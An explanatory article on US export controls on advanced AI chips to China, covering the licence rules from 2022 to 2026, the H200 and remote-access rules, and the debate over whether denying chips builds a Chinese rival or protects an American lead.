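# US restrictions on AI chip exports: do they push China to build its own industry, and how is the choice framed?

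## What the United States restricts, and how the rules have changed

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls. Later rules extended them to the memory used alongside such chips, more of the machines that make the chips and, in November 2026, the rental of their computing power from data centres in other countries. The government has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for licensed sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Until then, its default had been to refuse such licences.

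People disagree sharply about whether the policy works. Critics argue that without American chips, China will build its own industry sooner, and American firms will lose a market they cannot win back. Defenders answer that China cannot yet make enough good chips for itself, and that the shortage keeps its AI developers behind American ones. The policy consists of several controls with different targets and thresholds, though both sides tend to call it "the chip ban". An argument against one control may not apply to another.

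### Chips, and the firms that make them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to multiply very large tables of numbers. To train a language model, a computer repeats these multiplications many times, each time slightly adjusting the numbers that make up the model (its "weights"). Running the finished model takes more multiplication. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations in parallel, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough for it to keep working without waiting.

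US export controls try to limit compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.79 million hours of chip time. A single chip would have needed about 318 years, but DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which cuts the time to about two months. The chips exchange results constantly during training, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. After training, every answer the model gives a user also takes computing time.

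The AI chip industry spans several countries. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither owns a chip factory, so they send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other firms. For the best chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. The foundries depend on a few makers of chipmaking equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own firms at most of these steps. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC is the country's leading foundry.

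Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods that derive from American technology or tools. The rule covers shipments that an ordinary export rule would miss, such as an H200 chip sent from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. For advanced chips, the rule applies worldwide, as the National Law Review (2026) explains, and it also covers any foreign-made server that contains such a chip.

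The United States restricts three things: finished chips, chipmaking equipment, and remote access to chips. Limits on finished chips reduce what China can buy now, while limits on equipment reduce what it can make later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put both into a single rule in October 2022, and a year later it gave equipment its own rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The limits on remote access are the newest, and they cover chips outside China that Chinese customers use over a network. In 2026 the United States loosened one of these three controls and tightened another. BIS has also penalized violations of the equipment rules, announcing in February 2026 that Applied Materials would pay $252 million for illegal exports.

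### How a licence rule works

A licence requirement means the seller must apply for permission to export, so it is not quite a ban. The outcome depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and which review policy applies. The review policy sets how favourably officials should treat the application.

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication plus one addition), multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

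TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and without this correction a maker could make a chip look more powerful by quoting its fastest speed. Since October 2023, the strictest category has covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips that have high performance for their silicon area.

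The restrictions also depend on destination. Before the latest rule, advanced chips needed a licence for export to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rules are strictest for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts 24 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

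The licence requirement applies anywhere in the world if the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Some exporters came to doubt this during 2025, and BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. BIS also keeps an Entity List of specific firms that face restrictions of their own.

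The rules also set the review policy for applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. A few buyers, such as most of those in the United Arab Emirates, have a presumption of approval.

These parts can combine in odd ways. A Japanese company can buy an H200 for use in Tokyo without a licence. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre in Shanghai, officials have, since January 2026, reviewed its application case by case. If it wants the chip for a subsidiary in Tokyo, officials still presume that they should refuse.

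### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First chip and equipment controls | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China |
| 17 October 2023 | Revised chip and equipment rules | New performance tests; licences for 43 countries and for Chinese-owned firms anywhere; more equipment |
| 2 December 2024 | Memory and equipment rules | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List |
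| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing, with countries in three tiers |
| April 2025 | H20 restriction | Nvidia needs a licence for the chip it had weakened for China |
| May 2025 | End of the AI Diffusion Rule in practice | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| August 2025 | Revenue-share deal | Licences for the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue from China |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 decision | President Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales to China |
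| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's class, with conditions |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for large-scale renting to Chinese firms; five more licensed countries |

Early on, regulators and Nvidia's chip designers were largely responding to each other. The first rule, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarises, covered chips, supercomputers and chip manufacturing. It restricted a chip only if both its computing power and the speed of its links to other chips were high. Nvidia promptly sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but calculated about as fast as the chips they were based on. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

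A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the main fix was to replace the link speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP relative to chip area. This brought the H800 under the controls. BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop goods from reaching China through third parties. Nvidia then built the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's TPP but has fast memory. Fast memory is very useful for running a model, as opposed to training one.

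The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) set specific controls on high-bandwidth memory and also dealt with chipmaking equipment. This memory is a choke point because Chinese chip designers need it as much as Nvidia does. The United States also added 140 firms to the Entity List at the same time, including firms from Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as China, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

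In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have rationed AI chips worldwide. Close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access, embargoed countries would have had none, and dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, would have had national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to Allied rationing in the First World War. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS left the older controls in place without saying what would replace the rule, and no replacement came for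 eighteen months.

The H20 had meanwhile become a subject of bargaining. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales there. By August the administration had agreed to license the H20, and a comparable AMD chip, in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. The H20 had not changed between April and August, so its performance cannot explain the policy change.

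### The H200 rule of January 2026

An H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the January rule as a follow-up to Trump's announcement of 8 December, and the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and they were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The TPP ceiling seems to follow existing products closely. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, still faces a presumption of denial.

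Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take foundry capacity away from chips for those customers. A volume cap also limits exports of a given chip to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, to 50% of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States since that chip's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American users, it could send at most half a million to China. Read literally, the cap bars exports of any chip designed only for the Chinese market, because such a chip would have no American sales to count toward the limit.

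Other conditions bar military and military-intelligence users and weapons programmes from receiving the chips or using them over a network. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users that are based in China or seven other places, or have parent companies there. A buyer that rents out the chips needs permission to pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone not on that list.

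Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there before export, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The test checks that the chips are no more powerful than declared. It can't control where they go afterwards, so the rule relies on a Chinese buyer's promises to an American seller and whatever checks BIS can manage.

The laboratory requirement also lets the US government collect revenue, because chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for the test, and the government imposed a 25% tariff on chips of this class at the same time. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff and the licence rule use the same performance thresholds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as imports.

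BIS justifies the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a more modest aim than denying China the chips altogether. The bureau expected about 100 additional licence applications a year and did not guarantee that any would be approved. Whether any chips were shipped would also depend on Beijing.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

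While the argument about the H20 and H200 went on, Chinese companies could also rent compute. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, much of it for Chinese firms. Three gigawatts was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

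Much of this looked lawful. BIS had long advised that a firm selling computing time falls outside the export rules because it ships no commodity, software or technology to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025 the bureau warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence use, but it did not impose a general licence requirement.

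The rule of 16 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, goes much further. Its stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips to train advanced models. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. That Singapore firm rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

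Under the new rule a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre which gives companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Data centres that share work across a network count as one. For the H100, whose TPP is 15,832, the sum is short:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That fills 95 servers of eight chips each. It takes 334 B200 chips to reach the limit, and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks of that generation exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice as much in a year without a licence, although the comparison is loose because that rule counted shipments and the new threshold counts access. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 is perhaps a better comparison. Its 2,048 chips come to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. With 758 of those chips,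 the same training run would have taken about five months instead of two.

"Knowledge" covers more than certainty. A supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them, and if the data centre will not or cannot explain, the rule presumes that the supplier knew. The duty also applies to operators who imported nothing. If a data centre in Norway bought its chips for local customers and later turns them over to a Chinese firm above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence. According to the National Law Review, facilities inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule because nobody has exported their chips.

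BIS also now interprets a 2023 provision as already requiring a licence wherever a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This applies to data centres of any size, so a Chinese firm that rents 60 of the 100 chips at a small site would be covered, even though 60 chips is less than a tenth of the new threshold. BIS encourages companies that have broken the older requirement to report themselves, though Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first.

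The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Exports to about 45 countries now need licences, with case-by-case review for the five new ones. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent more than a certain number of them to a Chinese customer.

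Another exemption covers computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content. It would cover a social-media company's feed but not its chatbot. The exemption is uncertain, because Katten found a passage in the rule's preamble suggesting that recommender services still need a licence after 90 days.

A less noticed part of the November rule covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already required foundries to check on such customers. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is Chinese or from one of the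 five newly licensed countries.

The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates to 19 November. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule does not specify what officials will consider in those applications, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no answer by the deadline.

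The rule's legal basis is also open to question. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which implies that it once thought it lacked that power. The bill has passed the House but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing statute supports every part of the rule. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, after the rule takes effect and about a month before the data centres' deadline.

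## The case that blocking sales builds a Chinese rival

Jensen Huang argued against a ban on chip sales to China twice in the first week of December 2026, soon after Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive. In a written statement for two House committees, he said that banning all sales would push China to expand its own industry, and that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He also wrote that restrictions on Nvidia give Huawei an opening to develop competing chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that his opening statement to the Senate two days later was largely the same. He added that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

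Huang wants Nvidia to compete for Chinese customers within limits, without abolishing the controls. In his House statement, he accepts that national security sets some limits on sales. A year earlier, he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*

Nvidia has a lot to gain from selling chips to China. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg's analysts thought the H200 alone could earn $10 billion a year there, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). That is a good reason to check his claims, but people who sell no chips make much the same argument. Daniel Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that uncertain access to American technology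 convinced Chinese firms to invest in alternatives they could control. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly supported by corporations. Even researchers who favour governing AI through control of compute accept part of the point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that cutting China off strengthens its incentive to build a separate supply chain, but that building one would be "incredibly challenging".

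The backfire argument holds that denying chips to China strengthens Chinese chipmakers enough to leave the United States worse off. It is easily confused with the weaker claim that controls stop working after a while. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) makes only the weaker claim, finding little evidence that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long. Even a gap that closes after five years may be worth having. The controls backfire only if China ends up with a stronger chip industry than it would have built while buying from Nvidia, and the harm to the United States exceeds what it gained from the delay.

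### The version inside the White House

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, came to this argument in stages. In June 2025 he still said that leading American chips should not go to China, but he worried that tight limits on sales to the rest of the world would one day leave Americans saying, "All of a sudden, Huawei is everywhere", as Tom's Hardware reports. A month later he was defending sales of the H20 to China itself. He told Bloomberg that Nvidia could win a large share of the market with a less capable chip and deprive Huawei of sales it could use to grow and compete globally, according to Wccftech. His colleague Sriram Krishnan similarly said of the race with China that "the metric is market share" in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

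Sacks and Huang disagree about which chips to sell. Sacks wanted to sell "lagging" chips, to take business from Huawei without giving China the best American technology. Huang said in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could. Both positions have a drawback, because a stronger chip takes more customers from Huawei but also gives China more compute.

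### Huawei as the precedent

Supporters of the argument often cite Huawei, which the United States cut off from American suppliers in 2019 by putting it on the Entity List. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) reports that Huawei then increased its research spending proportionally more than any other major technology company. Huawei also launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which now runs on more than a billion devices. Its share of the world market for telecom equipment rose from 29% in early 2018 to 31% by 2024. ITIF estimates that American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

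Other figures in the same report count against this case. Huawei's share of the world smartphone market fell from 20% in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered to only 4% by the end of 2024. The share of the smartphone processor market held by HiSilicon, its chip design arm, fell from 16% in 2020 to zero in mid-2022, and was 4% in early 2025. Smartphone processors are probably the better comparison for AI chips, because both need advanced foundries. On that comparison, the controls badly damaged Huawei for several years before it partly recovered. ITIF also says Huawei had anticipated American action since 2012, so the sanctions cannot explain all of its preparation.

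### From lost orders to a funded competitor

For AI chips, the argument is that Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia would order from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers instead. Those makers would spend the revenue on research and factories. Engineers would learn to write software for the domestic chips, the software would improve, and eventually China would export the chips and software together.

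The first step holds only if the controls keep Nvidia chips from Chinese buyers. Smuggling and renting chips abroad both weaken it. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a case in which Singapore charged three men over $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. A company that smuggles or rents an Nvidia chip has less need to buy one from Huawei, so leaky controls give Huawei less protection from competition. The November 2026 remote-access rule, if it works, should therefore send more business to Huawei. The first step also requires that Washington be keeping Nvidia out, but in August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales that the United States had licensed.

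Chinese chips must also be good enough and plentiful enough for buyers to switch to them. In an interview with Huang in April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Huawei's 910C had roughly a third to half of the H200's performance on the main measures. Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many chips, and that China's abundant energy makes inefficient chips tolerable. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) disputed that the 910C is a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips. If domestic chips are too weak or too scarce, a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may not build its data centre, which is what defenders of the controls want.

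Investors expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit. Moore Threads raised about $1.13 billion when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose by 500%. Cambricon's had risen by 144% over the previous year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). But share prices are weak evidence of how many working chips a company can deliver.

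The revenue then has to pay for something the makers could not otherwise afford. The CSIS paper argues that "nearly as good" products can win market share, and that the income funds further investment. Krishnan applied the same reasoning to American exports, which he said reduce Huawei's revenue and so slow its progress. But the Chinese government can replace lost revenue. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the government was considering incentives worth up to $70 billion for its chip industry, equal to seven years of the H200 sales that Bloomberg's analysts thought possible. Sales have one advantage over subsidies, because customers find faults and tell the maker what to fix.

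Lost revenue could also slow American firms. CSIS warns that the controls cut the income that pays for American research. A different CSIS study from 2024, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no negative effect on innovation at thirty firms. But it predates the H20 restriction, which closed off more of Nvidia's Chinese business, so it doesn't show how larger losses would affect innovation. The government has also weakened this case for selling by taking 15% of H20 revenue. Axios pointed out that if money helps Chinese companies build faster, it should help American ones too.

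### What a learning curve adds

Manufacturers often become cheaper with practice. Workers make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of the chips on each silicon wafer works. A common way to model this assumes that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative output (everything the maker has ever produced) doubles. If the fall is 20%, then:

unit cost = starting cost × 0.8^(number of doublings)

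Suppose, as an illustration, that a Chinese company has made one million AI chips in total and now makes them for $10,000 each. When its total reaches two million, the cost per chip falls to $8,000, and at four million it falls to $6,400.

Protection from Nvidia could help the company produce the extra three million chips faster. At 500,000 chips a year, it needs six years. If the loss of Nvidia as a competitor lets it make two million a year, it needs only 18 months. Without protection, the company would have made 1.75 million chips in total by then, and its cost would still have fallen from $10,000 to about $8,350. So the controls would be responsible only for the further drop to $6,400.

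All of this assumes the company can make more chips when it receives more orders. If its factories are already at their limit of 500,000 chips a year and orders quadruple, output stays the same, and the cost after 18 months is still about $8,350. The extra customers join a waiting list or bid up the price, and the company gains no more experience from them.

Higher prices would give a Chinese rival money to expand, and the prospect of a market without Nvidia would give it a reason to. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because companies build factories for the demand they expect several years ahead. But a new factory needs chipmaking equipment, which the United States controls separately, and AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. The learning curve is therefore much more worrying if those other controls fail. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, points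 out that anyone who wants to sell Nvidia chips to China to contain Huawei has good reason to keep the equipment controls, and adds that Nvidia, as Huawei's competitor, would want them to stay.

Huang says Chinese factories are not a serious constraint. He told Patel that China had "plenty of logic" and plenty of an older type of high-bandwidth memory. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions". A month later he went further, saying China has "all the chips they need" and does not need Nvidia's, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

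Patel thought Huang was making two incompatible claims: that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips are much better, and that China would do the same things without Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that people with no better choice take the only one they have. The two claims are compatible if Chinese buyers prefer Nvidia but can fall back on domestic chips, so Huang's argument depends on China having enough of them.

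Suppose one H200 does the work of two Huawei chips, and a Chinese company buys an H200 and cancels an order for two of Huawei's. If nobody else wants those two chips, Huawei loses the sales and China's total compute stays the same. If Huawei has a waiting list, the next customer takes them, so Huawei loses nothing and China gains an H200. In the short run, while Huawei's factories are full, neither a ban nor American sales change how much Huawei produces, which undermines the argument that blocking sales helps Huawei and allowing them holds it back.

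### Software and foreign customers

Chips also need software. Most AI developers learned to program on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Rhodium Group judges it much easier to use than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's platform gets its value from developers, that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that the United States should not give them up. He said a computing platform is "hard to replace" once people have built on it, whereas customers can easily switch to another brand of car.

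Patel objected that Anthropic, an American AI developer, runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so good engineers can evidently move between platforms. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East or the developing world will prefer whatever runs well straight away. Both points seem reasonable. A leading laboratory can pay specialists to adapt its software, while a small company may just use the chips that a model's developer has already optimised it for.

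The software step works only if switching is possible but difficult. A ban can force Chinese developers to switch once, and the effort of switching back may then keep them on Huawei's platform. Huawei is also trying to make the switch easier, reportedly by building a tool that would let software written for CUDA run on Ascend chips. It used a similar approach with HarmonyOS, which could run Android apps until developers had written native versions.

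It is less clear that selling American chips would stop this. Rhodium Group expected Chinese firms to buy H20s and keep investing in Huawei's platform anyway, since Washington had already cut them off once and might do so again. Sales might reduce how many developers switch, or how quickly. That would help Nvidia, but much less than keeping the whole market would.

The last step is Chinese chip exports, which would hurt the United States most directly. Huang worries that popular Chinese AI models, many of which anyone can download, will come to run best on Huawei's chips, and that foreign customers will then buy those chips to run them. He told Patel that a DeepSeek model appearing first on Huawei would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. He has also said that Huawei is already exporting its technology. Huawei has succeeded abroad before with mobile network equipment. ITIF counts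 more than 3.2 billion people outside China who live in countries where 5G networks rely on it.

To repeat that with AI chips, China would need more chips than it uses itself. Those chips would also have to compete with American products, which Huawei's foreign customers, unlike its Chinese ones, are usually free to buy. Patel doubted that they could, since equipment controls keep China at about the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing while Nvidia moves towards 1.6. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more circuitry into the same area.) Huang replied that manufacturing matters less than people think. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 50 times better than the previous generation, while better transistors alone would have made them only about 75% better. If so, a good designer can achieve a lot with older factories, but Nvidia's gains do not show that Huawei can match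 them.

American policy could also limit Chinese chip exports. In mid-2025, Rhodium Group expected Washington to write security requirements into AI and trade deals with other countries to shut out Chinese suppliers. Chinese chipmakers could therefore dominate at home for years without winning many customers abroad, though exports remain a plausible long-term danger.

### The argument from dependence

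Some supporters of sales think China's reliance on American chips is useful in itself, beyond slowing Huawei down. Lutnick said the aim of allowing H20 sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's: Nvidia hooks China, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them".

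Washington could use that power by threatening to withdraw supplies during a dispute, or by attaching conditions to them, as it did with the H200. It also collects revenue, first through the 15% deal on the H20 and then through the 25% tariff on the H200, and Huang also points to the taxes and jobs that exports bring. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that if China builds a completely separate supply chain, the United States will find it harder to use chips to govern AI at all.

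But Chinese officials can see this strategy too. Dependence gives Washington influence only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and that possibility gives China a reason to avoid becoming dependent. Lutnick's choice of words probably strengthened that reason.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to develop its own chips "one way or another" and that American sales would only help it in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Dmitri Alperovitch, who supports tighter controls, called the addiction argument "ridiculous" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Patel pointed out that Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for years, yet strong Chinese competitors still emerged. Huang answered that software makes chips much harder to replace than cars, but this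 addresses the Tesla example better than the iPhone.

Rhodium Group pointed out another flaw in Sacks's approach. If Washington offers better chips whenever Huawei improves, Beijing has even more reason to support Huawei, because it would get both a stronger domestic industry and access to better American chips.

Sacks seemed to lose confidence quickly. Four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, he said that China was rejecting the chips because "they want semiconductor independence". The decision was meant partly to take market share from Huawei, he said, but he thought the Chinese government had "figured that out". Castro also acknowledges that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers, even when Washington permits one. If Beijing keeps Nvidia out, lifting the American restrictions cannot by itself take away Huawei's protected market.

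Supporters of the backfire argument can reply that the controls are what made Beijing so determined. They may be right, but that is mainly a criticism of the October 2022 decision. Rhodium Group thinks keeping China dependent was arguably viable before then but no longer is. So the United States may have made a mistake that resuming sales cannot undo. Huang told Patel that it was "not too late", though he said in the same sentence that the damage "has already happened".

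## The case that denying chips protects a lead

Defenders of the controls expect China to build its own AI chips whatever the United States sells. They worry about how much China could do with American chips in the meantime. They think AI may change the balance of power within a few years, and that an advantage in compute during those years is worth more than a share of the Chinese market afterwards.

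The best-known version of this case is *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. He dismisses the idea of making China dependent and wants the United States to sell the Chinese Communist Party no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, which he calls "perhaps the most important single action we can take". The same month he said that selling the H200 was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys a great deal of computing power, which would probably cost more if Chinese companies could bid for the same chips.

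American Compass, a conservative think tank critical of free trade with China, wants much the same policy as Amodei for different reasons. Amodei fears a dictatorship that uses AI to control its own people and overpower other countries. In its autumn 2025 policy framework, *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (also titled *Stop Selling the Rope*), American Compass warns that the United States will lose the AI chip industry to China as it lost the solar panel and telecom equipment industries.

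Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would have written the export limits then in force into law. One sponsor, Chris Coons, said that the United States cannot give China "the technological keys to our future" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025).

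### From chips to a lead

A developer has to divide its chips between training models, running the experiments that lead to better ones and answering users. A company with 100,000 chips that trains a model on 60,000 of them for three months has only 40,000 left for everything else. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that most gains in AI performance have come from using more compute. Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can work at once. Amodei expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with a huge number of copies doing expert work in parallel. A country that had the model but few chips could run far fewer copies.

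DeepSeek's success with relatively few chips seemed to undermine the case for denying chips to China. In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made the controls more important. Anthropic has since explained that better methods multiply what compute can do rather than replace it. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China and both learn to train a model with half as much, the United States still has a ten-to-one advantage.

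But that only works if both sides have the new method. A Chinese developer can close part of the gap by keeping a discovery to itself or by copying an American one. Anthropic says Chinese companies copy by training their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. It thinks distillation and loopholes in the chip controls explain why the best Chinese models were only months behind in May 2026. By this account, tighter chip controls alone would not secure a large lead.

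The case also depends on China being unable to replace the missing chips itself. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's 2026 output has 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Oren Cass, chief economist of American Compass, says in *Trump’s reversal on AI chips is a historic blunder* that China's share of the world's AI computing power fell from 33% to 14% after October 2022, while the American share rose from 51% to 74%. His figures fit the argument, but American companies were also spending heavily on data centres, which would have reduced China's share even without controls.

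In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology adviser now at Anthropic, compares China with where it would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe it, and supporters of the backfire argument have the same problem when they say how small Huawei would be without the controls. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that chips and the tools to make them are the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. The word "controllable" is important because Washington has little influence over how many engineers or power stations China has.

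If Chinese factories are already making all the chips they can, each American chip sold to China adds to China's supply. The sale can also leave the United States with fewer chips, because AI chips are often scarce. American Compass quotes Huang telling investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out".

If American users had 1,000 chips and Chinese users had 200, the ratio would be five to one. If Nvidia made 100 additional chips and sold them to China, the ratio would fall to 3.3 to one. If it diverted 100 chips from American customers to China instead, the ratio would fall to three to one. Most of the narrowing comes from China's gain. The January 2026 conditions that protect American buyers do not limit that gain, and the rule's volume cap, at half of American shipments, limits it only loosely.

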